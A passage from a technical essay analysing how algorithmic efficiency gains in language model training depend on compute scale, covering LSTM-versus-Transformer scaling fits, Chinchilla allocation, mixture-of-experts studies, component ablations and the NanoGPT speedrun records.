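Since the two curves have the same floor but different exponents, this is the changed-exponent shape from the first section. To reach the loss of an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer needs compute

C_T = (86.2/39.7)^(1/0.093) · C^(0.067/0.093) ≈ 4,175·C^0.7204

and the CEG function is

f(C) = C/C_T ≈ C^0.2796 / 4,175

The table shows some of its values.

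| LSTM compute (FLOPs) | Loss both reach | Transformer compute (FLOPs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 1.4×10^15 | 7× |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.9×10^16 | 26× |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 1.1×10^18 | 93× |
| 1.3×10^22 | 3.21 | 3.6×10^19 | 365× |
| 4.7×10^25 | 2.66 | 1.3×10^22 | 3,600× |

The ratio grows about 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, or 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's.

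At a loss of 5.3, the paper reports a ratio of 7.9×, whereas the rounded coefficients give 6.8×. Rounding the LSTM's exponent to three decimals can by itself shift the ratio by about 30%, which is enough to explain the difference. Reading the ratio off individual training curves instead of the fits gives 5.9×.

The two rows that contain 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for a frontier model in 2023, assign that budget to different models. In one, the LSTM has it, and the ratio is 365×. In the other, the Transformer has it, so the LSTM must reach a much lower loss than in the first case, and the ratio is 3,600×, or about 1,400× with the Retro Transformer. The paper's estimates for 2023 assign the budget to the Transformer.

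### Kaplan and Chinchilla allocation

A second gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute better between model size and data, without changing the architecture. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, an approach called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained that way. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traces Kaplan and colleagues' error to small models, a warmup of constant length, and a parameter count that left out the embeddings, in addition to the fixed learning-rate schedule described earlier.

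In Gundlach and colleagues' version of the older rule, a budget of C FLOPs gives

N = 3.6×10^(-6)·C^0.73 parameters and D = 4.6×10^4·C^0.27 tokens

They put these values into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to find the resulting loss. They then calculated how much compute a model with the best allocation would need for that loss, which is 5.4×10^19/(L − 1.69)^6.5. Dividing C by this amount gives the speedup from rebalancing:

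M(C) = 1.85×10^(-20) · C · (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

The bracket is the reducible loss under the older rule. Its first term comes from limited parameters and its second from limited data.

At 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, the older rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, which reaches a loss of 2.22 by the formula. The best allocation is 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.12. The 0.1 difference in loss corresponds to a speedup of 3.7×.

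This gain falls and then rises with compute, whereas the gain from the Transformer follows a power law. M(C) is 2.6 at 10^16 FLOPs, where the older rule makes models too small. It falls to 1 near 6×10^18, where the two rules agree, then rises to 1.2 at 10^20 and 7.3 at 10^23, as the older rule trains increasingly large models on too little text. Measurements at two budgets, one on each side of the minimum, could give the same speedup and make it look constant.

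For very large budgets, M(C) approaches a power law, 6.13×10^(-12)·C^0.508. Gundlach and colleagues suggest using this simpler expression from about 10^23 FLOPs upward, but at 10^23 FLOPs it gives M(C) ≈ 3, less than half the correct value. The expression omits the parameter term, which still makes up 13% of the reducible loss at that budget, and the exponent of 6.512 makes this small omission a large error.

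The gain from rebalancing is calculated rather than measured. The calculation assumes that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula holds far outside the range of their data, and that developers would otherwise have followed the older rule exactly.

### What made up the gain by 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results with estimates from other papers to reconstruct the total gain in training efficiency. At the 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, they estimate that the best methods were 3,360× as efficient as the LSTM. Moving from the LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan allocation accounts for 352× and rebalancing for another 3.7×, for a combined 1,309×. (The 352× is close to the 365× in the table only by coincidence.) The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models and about 1.3× for other improvements to the Transformer since 2017.

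The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total when factors are converted to logarithms so that they add. The first version of the paper gave different figures, 6,930× for 2023 and 21,400× for 2025, which commentators still quote. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, for example, quotes the 2025 figure.

Researchers usually describe such gains with one multiplier per innovation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a total gain of about 22,000× from 2012 to 2023, and a gain of 7.2× from the Transformer, with a 95% interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. (Gundlach and colleagues quote the Transformer estimate as 60×.) By the fits above, 7.2× is about right for an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOPs, but far too low for a frontier model. Applying 7.2× at every scale means attributing the rest of the observed gain to other innovations, when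 much of it could come from using the Transformer with more compute.

This also means that developers with larger compute budgets benefit more from algorithmic progress. By the same fits, a researcher who trains a Modern Transformer with 10^16 FLOPs would need about 15 times as much compute to match it with an LSTM. A company with the 2023 frontier budget would need about 3,600 times as much.

### The same models, growing at 63% or 0% a year

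When a speedup depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that differ only in training compute, which grows about 4.2-fold a year, in line with the historical growth of frontier budgets. All of the models use the same Modern Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design.

These models become 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, because the compute an LSTM would need to match their loss grows faster than their own compute. The rounded fits above give about 75%, since 4.2^0.388 is about 1.75. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant 2× advantage, so their growth rate is 0%. Against Kaplan-allocated Transformers, their advantage shrinks at small budgets, then levels off and grows as the budget increases.

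All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% is the yearly increase in compute needed to keep up using an LSTM, which nobody plans to do. Someone deciding whether next year's training method will be better than this year's needs to compare those two methods, and the speedup over an LSTM could keep growing with compute even if researchers stopped inventing anything. A yearly rate of progress therefore means little without the reference algorithm and the growth in compute over the same period.

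### How far the fits can be extended

The exponents come from a narrow range of compute. The largest Transformer in the experiments used about 2×10^17 FLOPs and the largest LSTM about 10^17, by the 6NT approximation. Estimating the gain in 2023 requires extending the Transformer's curve by a factor of about 65,000 and the LSTM's by several hundred million, to more than 10^25 FLOPs. The ratio rises only from 7× to about 14× over the LSTM's measured range of 10^16 to 10^17 FLOPs. This is good evidence against a constant multiplier at small scale, but the figures in the thousands depend on both power laws continuing to hold beyond the measured range.

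Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is to the gap between the two exponents by making it 25% smaller or larger. The result depends on which point of the curve stays fixed:

| Fixed point | Total with smaller gap | Total with larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 10^16 FLOPs | 485× | 35,860× |
| Constant of the power law | 17× | 2.16 million× |

The first row is the more sensible test. The second row keeps the constant fixed while the exponent varies, which also changes the predicted losses in the range where the researchers have data. If the LSTM's exponent rises from 0.067 to 0.0735 and its constant stays at 39.7, the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOPs falls from 5.3 to 4.5. With an exponent of 0.0605, it rises to 6.2. The experiments rule out both curves, so the enormous range in the second row is misleading.

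Even the first row spans a factor of 74. The statistical error of the fit is much smaller, since the 95% interval for the LSTM's exponent is ±0.001 and a 25% change in the gap is 0.0065. But that error only measures how well a straight line fits these runs. It excludes errors from the choice of training recipe, which are harder to estimate and probably larger. Refitting with assumed floors between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the total much less than changing the exponents did.

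The most likely source of such an error is the LSTM recipe. As the optimizer comparisons showed, a baseline whose settings suit only short runs can make a constant speedup look like a growing one. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate with equal care for each family and checked that two-layer LSTMs do worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size they tested. But they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs to compare their results with, whereas their Transformer's exponent agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in 2024. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the exponents.

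The way the LSTMs grow also makes the extrapolation uncertain. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the widest LSTM represents each with 384 numbers, so its embedding table takes up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer that processes the text. In the largest Transformer, more than half the parameters are outside the embeddings. An LSTM the size of a modern language model would also have most of its parameters outside the embeddings, probably in more than one recurrent layer, and its loss might fall at a different rate.

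Another weakness is that the fits use points from unfinished runs. The cosine schedule covers 40 tokens per parameter, so a model on the frontier at 20 tokens per parameter is only halfway through it. This affects both architectures, and it is unclear how much it changes the gap between their exponents.

The short sequences may instead make the Transformer's advantage look too small. When Kaplan and colleagues trained both architectures with a context of 1,024 tokens, the LSTMs matched the Transformers on tokens near the beginning of the context but fell behind on later ones. Sequences of 128 tokens leave out many of the later positions where the Transformer does better. However, the LSTM recipe cuts off the gradient after 32 tokens, which limits learning to dependencies within that span, and a longer limit might have helped the LSTM.

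Other studies, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, give mixed support for a difference in exponents. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformer speech models improve faster with scale than LSTM ones. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in how loss falls with more data across several architectures, including a mix of LSTM and Transformer.

The result applies to the LSTM as it existed around 2017, not to recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM, reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute, so some of the historical gain may have come from features that recurrent networks can also have.

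Gundlach and colleagues regard the improvements since 2017 as independent of scale because the exponents of the Retro and Modern Transformers differ by only 0.004. Taken literally, however, the two fits give a speedup of about 1.1× at 10^16 FLOPs and 2× at 1.3×10^22. A difference that looks negligible on the plot can almost double the speedup over six orders of magnitude of compute, and these experiments are too small to show whether the difference is real.

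### Do mixture-of-experts gains also grow?

The assumed 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models is the most disputed number in the reconstruction. These models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts, so they can have far more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models themselves. They took the 2× from earlier comparisons, several of which found a gain of just under 2× or less, and assumed it was the same at every scale.

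An early study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), found that adding experts lowers the loss by less as the underlying model gets larger, although it still predicted a benefit for models up to 900 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attribute this result to two of the earlier study's restrictions. It trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which was too little data for the larger ones, and it kept each expert the same size as the layer it replaced.

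Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of data and split the experts into smaller ones, with more of them active for each token. They call the number of pieces the granularity, G. From more than 100 runs they fitted

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the total number of parameters outside the embeddings. With the best settings, they estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOPs matches an ordinary Transformer trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the ratio exceeds 40× beyond 10^25 FLOPs. The second figure is a long extrapolation. Their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters in total, but only about one in 64 was active for each token, which puts the largest possible run at around 5×10^19 FLOPs.

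The growth from 20× to 40× over five orders of magnitude of compute is also slow. The speedup rises about 1.15-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.4-fold for the Transformer over the LSTM. At a fixed granularity, the fitted constants imply that reducible loss falls with compute at almost the same rate for both types of model, with exponents of 0.065 and 0.063. Most of the claimed advantage is therefore already present at 10^20 FLOPs, and much of the later growth comes from splitting the experts more finely as the budget rises.

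Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the growth more directly. Their "efficiency leverage" (EL) is the CEG under another name, with an ordinary Transformer as the baseline. They trained over 300 models and fitted separate rules for the best learning rate and batch size of each type, which guards against a badly tuned baseline. For every design they tested between 3×10^18 and 3×10^20 FLOPs, the ratio rose with compute. Their formula is

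EL = Â^(a + d·log C + β·log G + γ·(log G)²)

where Â is the share of active experts plus a small constant that limits the benefit of very sparse models. The coefficient d is negative, and because Â is below 1, this makes the ratio grow with compute.

For a design with 3.1% of experts active and a granularity of 12, Tian and colleagues predict a ratio of over 7× at 10^22 FLOPs. Their constants imply that the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.26 for each tenfold increase in compute. To test the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower final loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is strong evidence for a gain well above 2×, but a single pair of models cannot show that the ratio grows with compute.

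The two studies agree on the direction of the change but not on the size of the gain. At 10^20 FLOPs, Krajewski and colleagues' gain is 20×, while Tian and colleagues' formula gives about 5×, even with an equally small share of active experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses theory to identify conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants of the scaling law and not its exponents. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points to a limitation of most of the experiments, which vary the experts but keep the rest of the architecture fixed.

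Forethought concludes from the work of Krajewski, Tian and their colleagues that the reconstruction understates the importance of scale-dependent improvements. In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling experts may depend on compute, but place them outside the period they study. That is a reasonable defence of the 2× for models built by 2023. If 7× replaced it, the total would rise from 3,360× to about 11,800×, and the scale-dependent share of the logarithmic gain from 88% to about 97%. The example of a constant advantage over ordinary Transformers would also need changing, because the advantage of that series of models would then grow slowly.

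### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed sorting improvements by how their gains change with scale. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little, or does harm, at low compute. They classed the Transformer (an estimated gain of 20× to 50×) and mixture-of-experts models (7× to 11×) as compute-dependent. They classed layer normalization and rotary position encoding, at about 1.7× each, as compute-independent.

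Their range for the Transformer comes from two translation results in the paper that introduced it. A Transformer trained with 3.3×10^18 FLOPs did at least as well as an older system that had used 7.7×10^19, a ratio of 23×. A larger Transformer trained with 2.3×10^19 FLOPs performed about as well as an older system that had used 1.2×10^21, a ratio of 52×. The higher ratio for the larger model is consistent with a speedup that grows with scale, but the two results are for different language pairs. Both older systems are also ensembles, groups of models that make predictions together. Ensembles use a lot of compute for a modest gain, which inflates both ratios.

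Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests on small language models with about 50 and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps. These are the speedup ratios:

| Change to the baseline | Proposed group | 50M parameters | 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
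| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

In multi-query attention, the attention heads share some of their computations, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention with less memory traffic, so training takes less time but the same number of steps.

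The results support the classification less well than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. The two compute-dependent methods do better in the larger model, but neither has a ratio above 1, so the tests do not show the large benefit that defines the group. The reported ratios are also inconsistent with the reported losses. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), so by the paper's definition their ratios should be at least 1.

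The three supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage in the larger model, and their combined speedup fell by almost half. This fits a fading speedup better than a constant one, but two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two are too few to establish a trend.

Josephson (2025), one of the paper's authors, acknowledges in the commentary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the two categories are not cleanly separated. The team classified methods partly by whether they appeared only in the largest published models or also in small ones. This can be misleading, because developers may adopt a method for reasons unrelated to training efficiency. Multi-query attention, for example, became common in large models mainly because it makes generating text faster and uses less memory.

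Two labels also cannot describe a speedup that first shrinks and then grows, like the one from Chinchilla allocation. A CEG function can describe one, but estimating the function requires training runs at many compute budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues have so far published such runs only for models of up to 29 million parameters.

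## Whether separate improvements multiply together: component tests and the NanoGPT speedrun

A CEG function describes the gain from one change at many scales, but a modern training recipe combines dozens of changes. Researchers usually estimate their joint effect by multiplying the separate gains. Two groups have checked whether the gains do multiply in small language models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contributors have also set more than 80 records since 2024, nearly always by building on the previous record.

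### Removing parts from a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and retuned the learning rate after each swap. They then compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached.

| Newer component | Older component | Speedup from the newer one |
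|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate decay | Inverse-square-root decay | under 1.05× |

SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, applies the same learning rate to every parameter. RMSNorm is a simplified form of layer normalization.

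The Retro Transformer from the previous section reverts everything in this table except the optimizer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version needs 3.55× less compute than the retro one, but the measured ratio is only 1.33×. Compared with the LSTM, the predicted ratio is 21.7× and the measured ratio is 7.9×.

The second comparison adds little to the first, because the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer contributes about 6× to both the prediction (21.7 / 3.55 = 6.1) and the measurement (7.9 / 1.33 = 5.9). The same few components cause the overestimate in both comparisons.

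The size of the overestimate depends on how the joint gain is measured. The 1.33× comes from scaling curves fitted to compute budgets of at least 10^16 FLOPs, but the Transformers reach a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15, below the fitted range. Individual training curves give a joint gain of 2.7×, which would make the product too high by a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2.7 when the joint gain is 1.33×. The training-curve figure is probably better because it needs no extrapolation. The reconstruction of progress up to 2023 uses 1.33× for improvements to the Transformer since 2017, and using 2.7× instead would double the estimated total.

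### Removing a part and adding it are different tests

Gundlach and colleagues explain the overestimate with an analogy. The engine of a Ford Model T might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the rest of the modern car suits a different engine. Someone who swapped old parts into the modern car one at a time would count some of the same incompatibility against each part, so the product of the losses would be too large. An optimizer's benefit similarly depends on the architecture. Adam speeds up Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or RMSProp.

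If this explanation is right, adding the new components to the old recipe one at a time should have the opposite bias. Suppose the old recipe needs 25 units of compute, a recipe with either one of two new components needs 20, and a recipe with both needs 10. The true joint gain is 25/10, or 2.5×. Removing either component from the new recipe doubles the compute, so multiplying the separate gains gives 4×, which is too high. Adding either one to the old recipe gives a gain of 25/20, or 1.25×, and multiplying those gains gives 1.56×, which is too low. With two components, the product of the two estimates always equals the square of the true joint gain (4 × 1.56 ≈ 2.5²), so if one test overestimates the gain, the other must underestimate it by the same factor.

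Components that fix the same problem reverse the pattern. If either component alone cut compute from 25 to 12.5, and adding the other cut it only to 10, the joint gain would be 2.5×. The addition test would give 2× for each component, and the product, 4×, would overestimate the joint gain. The removal test would give 1.25× for each, and the product, about 1.56×, would underestimate it. "Sub-multiplicative" can therefore describe parts that duplicate each other, if the gains come from the addition test, or parts that depend on each other, if they come from the removal test.

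Sanderson and colleagues used the addition test. They added layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention to a baseline, first separately and then together:

| Model | Product of separate speedups | Measured joint speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50M parameters | 3.65× | 3.48× |
| 110M parameters | 1.92× | 1.80× |

The joint speedup is about 5% below the product of the separate speedups in both models, but the measurements are probably too imprecise to show that the improvements overlap slightly. FlashAttention should leave the number of steps unchanged, yet its measured speedup in the smaller model was 1.06×, an error as large as the shortfall.

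Multiplying the separate speedups therefore worked well in one study and poorly in the other. The studies differ in the components, the model sizes and the direction of the test, and neither tested both directions on the same components.

### Savings within a training step

Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so the speedup from a method that only reduces the number of steps multiplies exactly with the speedup from one that only makes each step faster. FlashAttention made steps faster, which shortened Sanderson and colleagues' smaller run from 106 to 83 minutes, a speedup of 1.28×. If layer normalization and rotary encoding add no time per step, their joint speedup of 3.48× in steps combines with FlashAttention's to give about 4.4× in time.

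Faster versions of two different parts of the same step follow another rule, because the seconds they save add up. Suppose attention takes 30% of the step time and becomes 3× faster, while another part takes 50% and becomes 2× faster. The first change removes 20% of the original time and the second removes 25%:

| Change | Remaining step time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attention only | 80% | 1.25× |
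| Other part faster only | 75% | 1.33× |
| Product of the two speedups | 60% | 1.67× |
| Both changes together | 55% | 1.82× |

In general, if the two changes remove shares a and b of the original step time, the joint speedup is

S = 1/(1 − a − b)

while the product of the separate speedups is 1/((1 − a)(1 − b)), which is always smaller. The second change looks better when it comes second. On its own it is worth 1.33×, but after the first change it cuts the step from 80% to 55% of the original time, a ratio of 1.45×. The same piece of code earns a higher ratio because everything else has become faster.

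### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun provides a long public history of changes made one after another. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets the task of training a language model to a loss of at most 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The loss is measured on a fixed set of about 10.5 million tokens from FineWeb, a dataset of web text. The target loss comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes on the same hardware.

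Contestants may change the architecture, optimizer, batch size and code, but not the stream of training and validation text. Since the loss varies between runs, each entry needs enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that its average loss meets the target. After record 21, Jordan also banned extra compiler settings, which could save a few seconds of training but add half an hour of untimed preparation.

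The largest steps came early:

| Date | Time | Main changes | Ratio to the record just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's baseline | |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 1.43× |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimizer | 1.26× |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | New activation function, normalization inside attention, new initialization | 1.47× |
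| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 min | Extra connections between layers, a cap on output scores | 1.32× |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | Longer context with FlexAttention, a library for efficient attention | 1.43× |

The speedups from these five steps multiply to 5×. Smaller improvements, some made between the records listed in the table, brought the time to just under three minutes in January 2025. By then a run used 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the baseline.

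Progress then nearly stopped until July 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), by the contributor who found most of the improvements in the period it covers, describes 16 changes that brought the time to 2 minutes 20 seconds. It gives their rough effects in seconds, which is a sensible unit for savings that add. Each change saved between 0.5 and 4 seconds, for a total of 28. Saving one second shortens an 80-second run by 1.3%, a much larger gain than when runs took 45 minutes.

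In May 2026 the record fell to 81.2 seconds. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that the company's automated research system had found a recipe that took 77.5 seconds. The previous best was 79.7 seconds. The new recipe is about 35 times as fast as the original baseline.

Times this close can be compared only if they were measured on the same machine. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, the account of the May record, djdumpling (2026) reports that the previous recipe took about 81.8 seconds officially and 85.9 seconds on a rented machine with the same type of processor. The difference is larger than the combined gain from several recent records. The timing rules have also changed, and re-timing record 21 under the new rules added almost four seconds, although the method was the same.

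### How a lower loss becomes a shorter run

The May 2026 record shows how contestants trade loss for time. An attention layer's output for a token partly repeats information from the token itself, which the model already carries forward by another route. The new method subtracts some of this repeated information, in an amount the model learns for each attention head.

On djdumpling's development machine, which had eight newer H200 processors, the results were:

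| Version | Scheduled steps | Time | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous recipe | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.2794 |
| Previous recipe, cut short | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.2832 |
| New method | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.2787 |

Cutting 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds but left the old recipe's loss above the target. The new method lowered the loss enough to meet the target in the shorter run, but its extra computation added 1.09 seconds. The net saving was 0.55 seconds, a speedup of 1.007×. If the method's subtraction had added twice as much time, the run would not have set a record, even with the same reduction in loss.

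### Why the record ratios always multiply

Let T₀ be the baseline's time and T₁, T₂ and so on the times of later records. Multiplying the successive ratios gives

(T₀/T₁) · (T₁/T₂) · … · (Tₙ₋₁/Tₙ) = T₀/Tₙ

because every intermediate time cancels. This is true of any list of times, whether the changes help each other, overlap or have nothing to do with each other. The speedrun's ratios therefore cannot be evidence that improvements multiply. Each ratio is the value of a change on top of the changes before it, and a different order would have given different ratios with the same total.

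The clearest example is Muon, which gave a 1.26× speedup when it entered the speedrun. Srivastava (2025), in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, recombined the speedrun's components to compare Muon with AdamW in a modern, tuned Transformer. AdamW took 10 minutes 15 seconds and Muon took 6 minutes 7 seconds, a ratio of 1.68×. Later work on Muon explains part of the increase from 1.26×. An improved version gave another 1.12× in record 4, and sharing its computation among the processors gave 1.16× in record 6. The three ratios multiply to 1.63×. But Srivastava's two models differ in other ways, which Srivastava could not quickly tune away. The AdamW model uses the same weights for its embeddings and output layer, and only the Muon model caps its output scores.

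Failed entries are also hard to interpret in isolation. When djdumpling let the model learn how sharply each attention head should focus, every head returned to about the existing setting within 200 steps. The recipe already contained adjustments that did this job, but the 2024 baseline lacked them, so the same idea might have been worth several percent there. djdumpling also found it easier to add a component than to replace one. A replacement has to beat a component that people have tuned for months along with everything around it, while an addition only has to be better than nothing.

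The order of records also affects how much credit goes to better algorithms and how much to faster code. Hans Gundlach, who led the component study, estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that nearly all of the speedrun's total gain came from using fewer FLOPs, and that everything else contributed only about 1.1×. Yet three early records that mainly made the code or arithmetic faster (sharing Muon's computation, upgrading the PyTorch library and using lower-precision numbers) multiply to 1.33×. Both can be true if other changes saved FLOPs but made the remaining ones slower. Sharing Muon's computation, for example, removed an overhead that Muon had added. Gundlach also used AI models to estimate the FLOP counts, so the 1.1× is approximate.

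A separate optimizer track avoids some of these problems by counting steps instead of seconds and allowing changes only to the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, initialization and some other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents worked on this track. They lowered the record from 2,990 to 2,930 steps, a ratio of 1.02×, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 processor-hours. Because the architecture is fixed, this ratio measures only the effect of changes to the training procedure, but that effect still depends on the architecture.

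### METR's classification of the records

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the speedrun in 2026 to study how AI agents might contribute to AI research. Its data cover 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes, a total speedup of 31×. A METR researcher classified each record, with help from an AI coding tool, by how deep its idea was and where the idea came from.

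"Shallow" records use a new library or tune a setting, and "moderate" ones adapt a known method in a way that takes expertise. Together these account for about 21× of the 31×. That leaves only about 1.5× for "deep" ideas and the one breakthrough METR names, Muon. By origin, the speedup divides as follows:

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | A newer version of FlashAttention | 6.7× |
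| Adapted with significant changes | Connections between early and late layers, borrowed from image models | 3.0× |
| Invented in the speedrun | Muon | 1.6× |

Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants first caught up with published research and then had to find something new. By then the remaining gains were small, and records 22 to 77 improved the time by an average of only 1.3% each.

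These totals also depend on the order of the records. Srivastava's 1.68× for Muon is larger than METR's figure for all the inventions together, because Muon's first version accounts for only 1.26× in the record sequence. The table shows fairly well when the training time fell, but it is a poor measure of how much inventions contributed compared with imports. As METR points out, it also leaves out the ideas that failed, so it cannot show how much work each kind of gain required.

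Four of the 77 records name an AI agent alongside a human contributor. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, about the same as it rated a random sample of recent human records. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

### Do the gains carry over to large models?

Jordan accepts that some speedrun methods probably won't work in much larger models, especially methods that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores. The speedrun took that cap from Gemma 2, a family of much larger Google models, so it is not obvious in advance which methods will fail. Gundlach adds that some changes may work at only one scale, such as a learning rate tuned for this exact model and run length. In a contest with one model size and one target loss, such changes count as much as general improvements.

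The speedrun is also too short for methods that need many steps to show a benefit. djdumpling tried several optimizers that rely on slow averages of past gradients or parameters, including AdEMAMix, and none helped in about 1,450 steps. One of AdEMAMix's averages reaches back tens of thousands of steps, and AdEMAMix was among the best optimizers in the much longer runs of Semenov and colleagues. The speedrun can therefore miss good methods as well as favour bad ones. In early 2025 it used 0.73 billion tokens, only about 6 per parameter, which is far fewer per parameter than large models use. Such short runs also make any method that gives a fixed saving look better, because the saving is a larger share of the run.

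The best evidence on the other side comes from models about ten times as large. In October 2024, Jordan scaled the current recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters without redesigning it. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, for $233 of computing, compared with $576 for Karpathy's reproduction, a ratio of 2.5×. The small model's speedup at the time was between 3.4× and 3.8×, so most of the gain carried over to the larger model, though the 2.5× compares the cost of reaching a benchmark score and the small model's figure compares the time to reach a given loss. Gundlach also finds similar gains at the two sizes, slightly larger in the small model. In the speedrun's medium track, for a model with 350 million parameters, most of the improvement came almost at once, when contestants adopted the small track's methods.

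People have since used some of these methods outside the contest. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy on nanochat, which now trains a model better than the original GPT-2 in about three hours for $73. Many of nanochat's recent improvements came from the speedrun. METR notes that the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 use Muon. These cases show that at least some methods carry over, but not that they keep their original speedup ratios. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's speedup fell to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters, which is a reason to check the ratio again at each new size.

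Even a method that works perfectly in a large model may be nothing new to the model's developer. The imported ideas, which account for the largest share of the speedrun's gain, were already public, and large models already used several of them, such as rotary encoding. By METR's figures, adapted and invented ideas together account for about 4.8× of the 31× speedup. A leading company could gain only from that part, and only where its own researchers had not already found something similar.

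## Yearly rates of progress estimated from published models

Estimates of progress across AI research rely on published models that differ in size, training data and purpose. The field has no equivalent of the speedrun's dated log, which covers every record on one task and one type of hardware. The estimates usually give a yearly rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year.

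If the compute falls by a factor R over P years, the yearly factor is

g = R^(1/P)

and the halving time in months is

T = 12·P·ln 2 / ln R

Some papers call the halving time T the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, and the two are equal. Efficiency grows 1.7× a year if T is 16 months, 2.8× if it is 8 months, and 8× if it is 4 months.

The yearly rate depends on the dates chosen as much as on the total gain. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* converts the speedrun's total gain of about 30× into 1.6× a year over the seven years from GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026. The contest began in 2024, and over two years the same gain would be about 5.5× a year. The longer period is more sensible because many records used methods that other researchers had published since 2019.

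### Image classification from 2012 to 2019

The first widely used estimate came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Its baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The threshold was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the correct label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the images.

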